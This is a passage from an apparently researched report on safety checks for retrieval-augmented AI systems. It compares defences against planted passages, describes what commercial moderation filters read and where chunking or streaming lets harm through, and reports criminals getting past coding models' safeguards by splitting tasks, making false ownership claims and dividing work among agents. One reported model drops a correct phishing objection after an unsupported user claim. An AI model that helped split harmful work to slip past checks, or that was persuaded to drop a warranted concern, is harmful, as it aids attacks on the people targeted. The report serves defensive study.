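RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, has the language model answer the question from each passage separately and then combines the answers into one. A false passage can change only the answer drawn from it, so accurate passages should outweigh false ones as long as they are more numerous and agree with each other.

Jiao and colleagues compared RobustRAG with their own system. The table shows how often the final answer contained the planted claim when three or five of ten candidate passages were false, averaged over the three question sets.

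| Model and number of false passages | No defence | RobustRAG | GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, three | 71.3% | 27.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama-2-13B, five | 81.3% | 70.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o, three | 25.3% | 27.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o, five | 31.0% | 33.3% | 3.3% |

RobustRAG helped Llama-2 a great deal when three passages were false but much less when half were, as expected of a method that relies on most passages being accurate. It didn't help GPT-4o in either case. The comparison comes from the developers of GuardRAG, a rival system, and uses an attack with the kind of tight groups that GuardRAG looks for, so it probably shows GuardRAG at its best.

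Isolation could block some compositional harm without a detector. A model that reads only the geography book can report where the Varn live, and a model that reads only the rant can report that someone wants the lower town emptied, but neither has enough information to write that the Varn should be driven out. This protection fails if the aggregation step joins the two answers, for example by giving both to another language model to summarise, because that model then has the combined input in shorter form.

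Legitimate answers that need two sources, such as the company's 25% increase in revenue, are lost in the same way, which could be a serious drawback. HotpotQA, one of the three collections in the comparison, consists of questions that need several steps of reasoning, but a test with planted passages does not separate this loss from the benefit of resisting those passages.

Applying these results to hate speech requires further assumptions. The tests of GuardRAG, RobustRAG and Kumar and colleagues' RAGuard used factual questions with short correct answers, and Kumar and colleagues explicitly exclude attempts to manipulate opinions. A question about what should happen in the lower town has no agreed answer, so passages can't be counted as correct or incorrect. If six of ten retrieved forum posts are hostile to the Varn, an aggregation rule may keep the hostility because it is the majority view.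 GuardRAG may remove the six posts because they resemble each other, but it would be just as likely to remove six similar posts defending the Varn.

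## Reports from deployed systems

Researchers assembled the inputs for nearly all the tests so far. Less is known about the systems that companies run, but companies usually document what text each check receives. That text determines whether a check could connect the two Varn documents.

### What commercial checks receive

The table draws on Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* and Google Cloud's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation*, along with related guides from Microsoft and NVIDIA.

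| Check | What it receives | Does it read several documents together? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, harm categories | The prompt or the response, cut into chunks if long | Only if they fit in one chunk |
| Microsoft, default harm check on prompts | The latest user message | Only if the application puts them in that message |
| Microsoft, Prompt Shields | The prompt and up to five documents | Unclear, but it gives each document its own verdict |
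| NVIDIA, sample Llama Guard setup | The user's message and the response | No |
| NVIDIA, fact check | The response and the retrieved chunks | Yes, but only to check factual support |
| Google Cloud, Gemini filter | User input, tool input or output | Only if the operator sends them together |

Cloudflare runs its checks on a gateway, a service that passes requests from an application to a language model and returns the answers. A RAG application normally combines the documents and the question before sending them to the gateway, so Cloudflare's safeguard, Llama Guard 3, should read a short input whole. Cloudflare splits longer prompts and responses into chunks and sends each to the safeguard in a separate request. The page doesn't give the length at which splitting starts, the chunk size or whether chunks overlap, so an operator can't tell from it which documents the safeguard would read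 together.

Cloudflare says this approach ensures "comprehensive moderation". That is a reasonable description for hidden passages, since the system checks all of the text and chunking greatly improved Llama Guard 3's detection of such passages in tests. But if A1 and B1 end up in different chunks, neither request contains a call to drive out the Varn.

Operators can set each of 13 categories of harm to block, flag or ignore. Blocking only the hate category, which may seem the natural setting for a hate-speech policy, nearly doubled Llama Guard 3's misses on HateCheck.

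The response check also depends on how the application delivers its answers. Many chatbots stream them, showing users the words as the model produces them. On one of Cloudflare's two interfaces, the gateway checks a streamed response and logs the result but doesn't block anything. An operator who relies on the check to catch a combination that the model has spelled out would therefore get only a log entry. On the other interface, the gateway holds back the whole answer until the check is complete, so the answer no longer streams.

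Microsoft checks for harmful content and planted instructions separately. For language models on Azure, its cloud platform, Microsoft by default checks the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. This check covers retrieved documents together with the question if an application pastes them into that message, but not if it puts them in the system message, where developers usually give the model its instructions. When a user spreads a harmful request over two messages, the check on the second message covers only half of the request.

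Prompt Shields, Microsoft's detector for planted instructions, takes a prompt and up to five documents and returns a separate yes-or-no verdict for each document. The detector could still process the documents together, but it doesn't return a verdict on any combination of them.

Azure's text check accepts up to 10,000 characters at a time, and Microsoft tells customers to split longer texts. Some gateways from other companies split them automatically. *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, the documentation for the AISIX gateway, describes checking every chunk in its own call, one after another, with no cap on the number of chunks. LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* describes splitting long prompts at the same 10,000-character limit.

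An ordinary RAG input may fit within that limit. Five passages of just over 1,000 characters each, the smallest that She and colleagues used, take up about half of it. Longer documents can exceed it. The related documents in one *RAG-Safety-Bench* example would have to be split across at least four calls, and no call would contain both the first paragraph and the last.

In a guide to moderation for RAG, NVIDIA states that a safety model can scan both the retrieved data and the response before the user gets an answer. The guide's sample configuration runs Llama Guard only on the user's message and the response, so a developer who copied it would not check the retrieved documents for harmful content.

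Mintlify's *Retrieval Rails*, a guide to NeMo Guardrails hosted outside NVIDIA's website, includes sample code that checks retrieved chunks one at a time for personal data, such as phone numbers. The code either masks the data or drops the chunk.

NVIDIA's fact check is the only one in the table that always uses the retrieved chunks together. A language model judges whether the chunks, as evidence, support the response. Like Granite Guardian's similar check, this check would probably approve a harmful answer that the documents support, even though the judging model receives all the text needed to recognise the harm. *Retrieval Rails* shows how to replace the judging model's instructions, so an operator could add a similar check for harm.

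Google Cloud recommends a similar approach, using a Gemini model as a filter with written instructions that the operator can change. An operator could send it several retrieved documents at once and ask what they imply together. General-purpose models did better than specialised safeguards on soft hate speech and on sets of images, which is some reason to expect this to work. But the sample instructions would need rewriting. Their examples of unsafe input include off-topic conversations about politics, religion and social issues, so a filter that followed them might block a large share of ordinary news.

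Operators cannot tell from a description of what a check reads how often its verdicts are correct. Llama Guard 3, for example, missed most of AgentHazard's tasks even when it received every step. Providers can also change the model behind a check, as Cloudflare warns it may, so an operator's own test results can go out of date.

### Criminals who split their requests

Prompt logs, the records AI tools keep of what users type, provide some direct evidence of how people get past these protections. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected logs from criminals' computers that ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini, and published its findings in *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026). According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the criminals had exposed the logs online by mistake.

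Researchers found that criminals effectively bypassed the models' protections by dividing risky work across several sessions and files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* presents this as the main finding and describes the fragments as too small for any single request to look harmful.

Cisco Talos makes a weaker claim, listing splitting a task into pieces as one of several methods that worked. It says one of the most common methods was an unverified claim to own the targeted equipment. It describes the pieces as separate enough to get past the models' protections, but this doesn't mean each piece was harmless. A person or a stricter safeguard might have objected to some of the requests these models accepted.

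The clearest example of splitting is Hephaestus, a toolkit that the company Oasis Security analysed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that its operators divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents with different roles. No agent had the whole aim, and no single task resembled a complete attack. Cisco Talos adds that the operators described the tasks in neutral words. A safeguard that inspected each task alone would therefore have had little to detect, like a per-document filter that receives the geography book.

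In another case, a user with little programming skill asked for software that floods a server with traffic, supposedly to test protection for a home network. The model supplied the basic tool and objected only later, when the conversation contained more signs of an attack, including almost 2,000 connected televisions. A safeguard that rereads a growing conversation could also act too late, because the early requests look harmless until the later ones arrive. A RAG system has an advantage because all the retrieved documents are available before the model answers.

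More context can also turn a correct judgment into a wrong one. A model helping with a bulk-mail operation warned at first that the messages were close to phishing. It withdrew the objection when the user claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were former users of the site. The datasets had names suggesting that the addresses came from other companies, but the model made up an explanation for the names.

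The model had already identified the conflicting evidence but gave more weight to one reassuring claim, which is a different failure from missing a connection. A safeguard might fail in a similar way if a retrieved document falsely described a hateful passage as satire.

These logs can't show how often criminals split their requests or how often splitting works. They come from people who failed to protect their own files, so more careful criminals are probably missing. People who gave up after a refusal may also be underrepresented. Cisco Talos's conclusion that guardrails gave little protection therefore applies to the cases it recovered, but may not apply to all attempts.

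The records of some of those cases are also incomplete. Axios reports that a French-speaking hacker used AI to help collect credentials and source code from 54 systems. Cisco Talos recovered the hacker's instruction files and output, but no conversation with the model, so it is unknown whether the model ever refused.

Logs from criminals also contain no information about false alarms. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios that models have to support people who look for security flaws for a living. Their requests can resemble parts of an attack, so a safeguard strict enough to stop most attacks that are split into parts might also block much of their work.

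The examples mostly concern refusals by the models that did the work, so they are weak evidence about separate safeguards such as Cloudflare's. They also concern cybercrime, and someone who wants hateful text may have less need to split requests because one request is usually enough. One criminal in the logs switched to a model without restrictions instead of splitting requests.

### Harmful messages on a network of AI agents

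Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. An agent that reads a thread receives messages from many authors at once as input. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) analyses a public archive of the site covering January 28 to February 5, 2026.

The study classifies 28.7% of posts as related to safety. Its six categories include ethics, consciousness and protection against attacks, so the figure is not a rate of harm. It could include both a post that contains a planted instruction and a post that warns other agents about it.

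A narrower detector searches for patterns typical of particular attacks, such as hidden instructions and attempts to extract data. It also looks for anti-human rhetoric, its closest category to hate speech. Pattern matching takes little enough computation to run on a whole network, but it can miss many attacks and flag many harmless messages, as the keyword filter in Rai's test did. A count of flagged messages could therefore be well above or below the number of real attacks.

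Even a perfect count of harmful messages would leave out harm spread across a thread, such as when one post says the Varn live in the lower town and a reply says everyone there should be driven out.

The archive has some of the information needed to look for such cases. *Agents in the Wild* uses the archive to build a graph that links each comment to the message it answers, and measures how often agents reply to each other and how deep the threads go. A classifier could use the same links to read every comment together with its parent. This would cover the direct reply about the lower town, but not two unrelated posts that an agent happens to read together.
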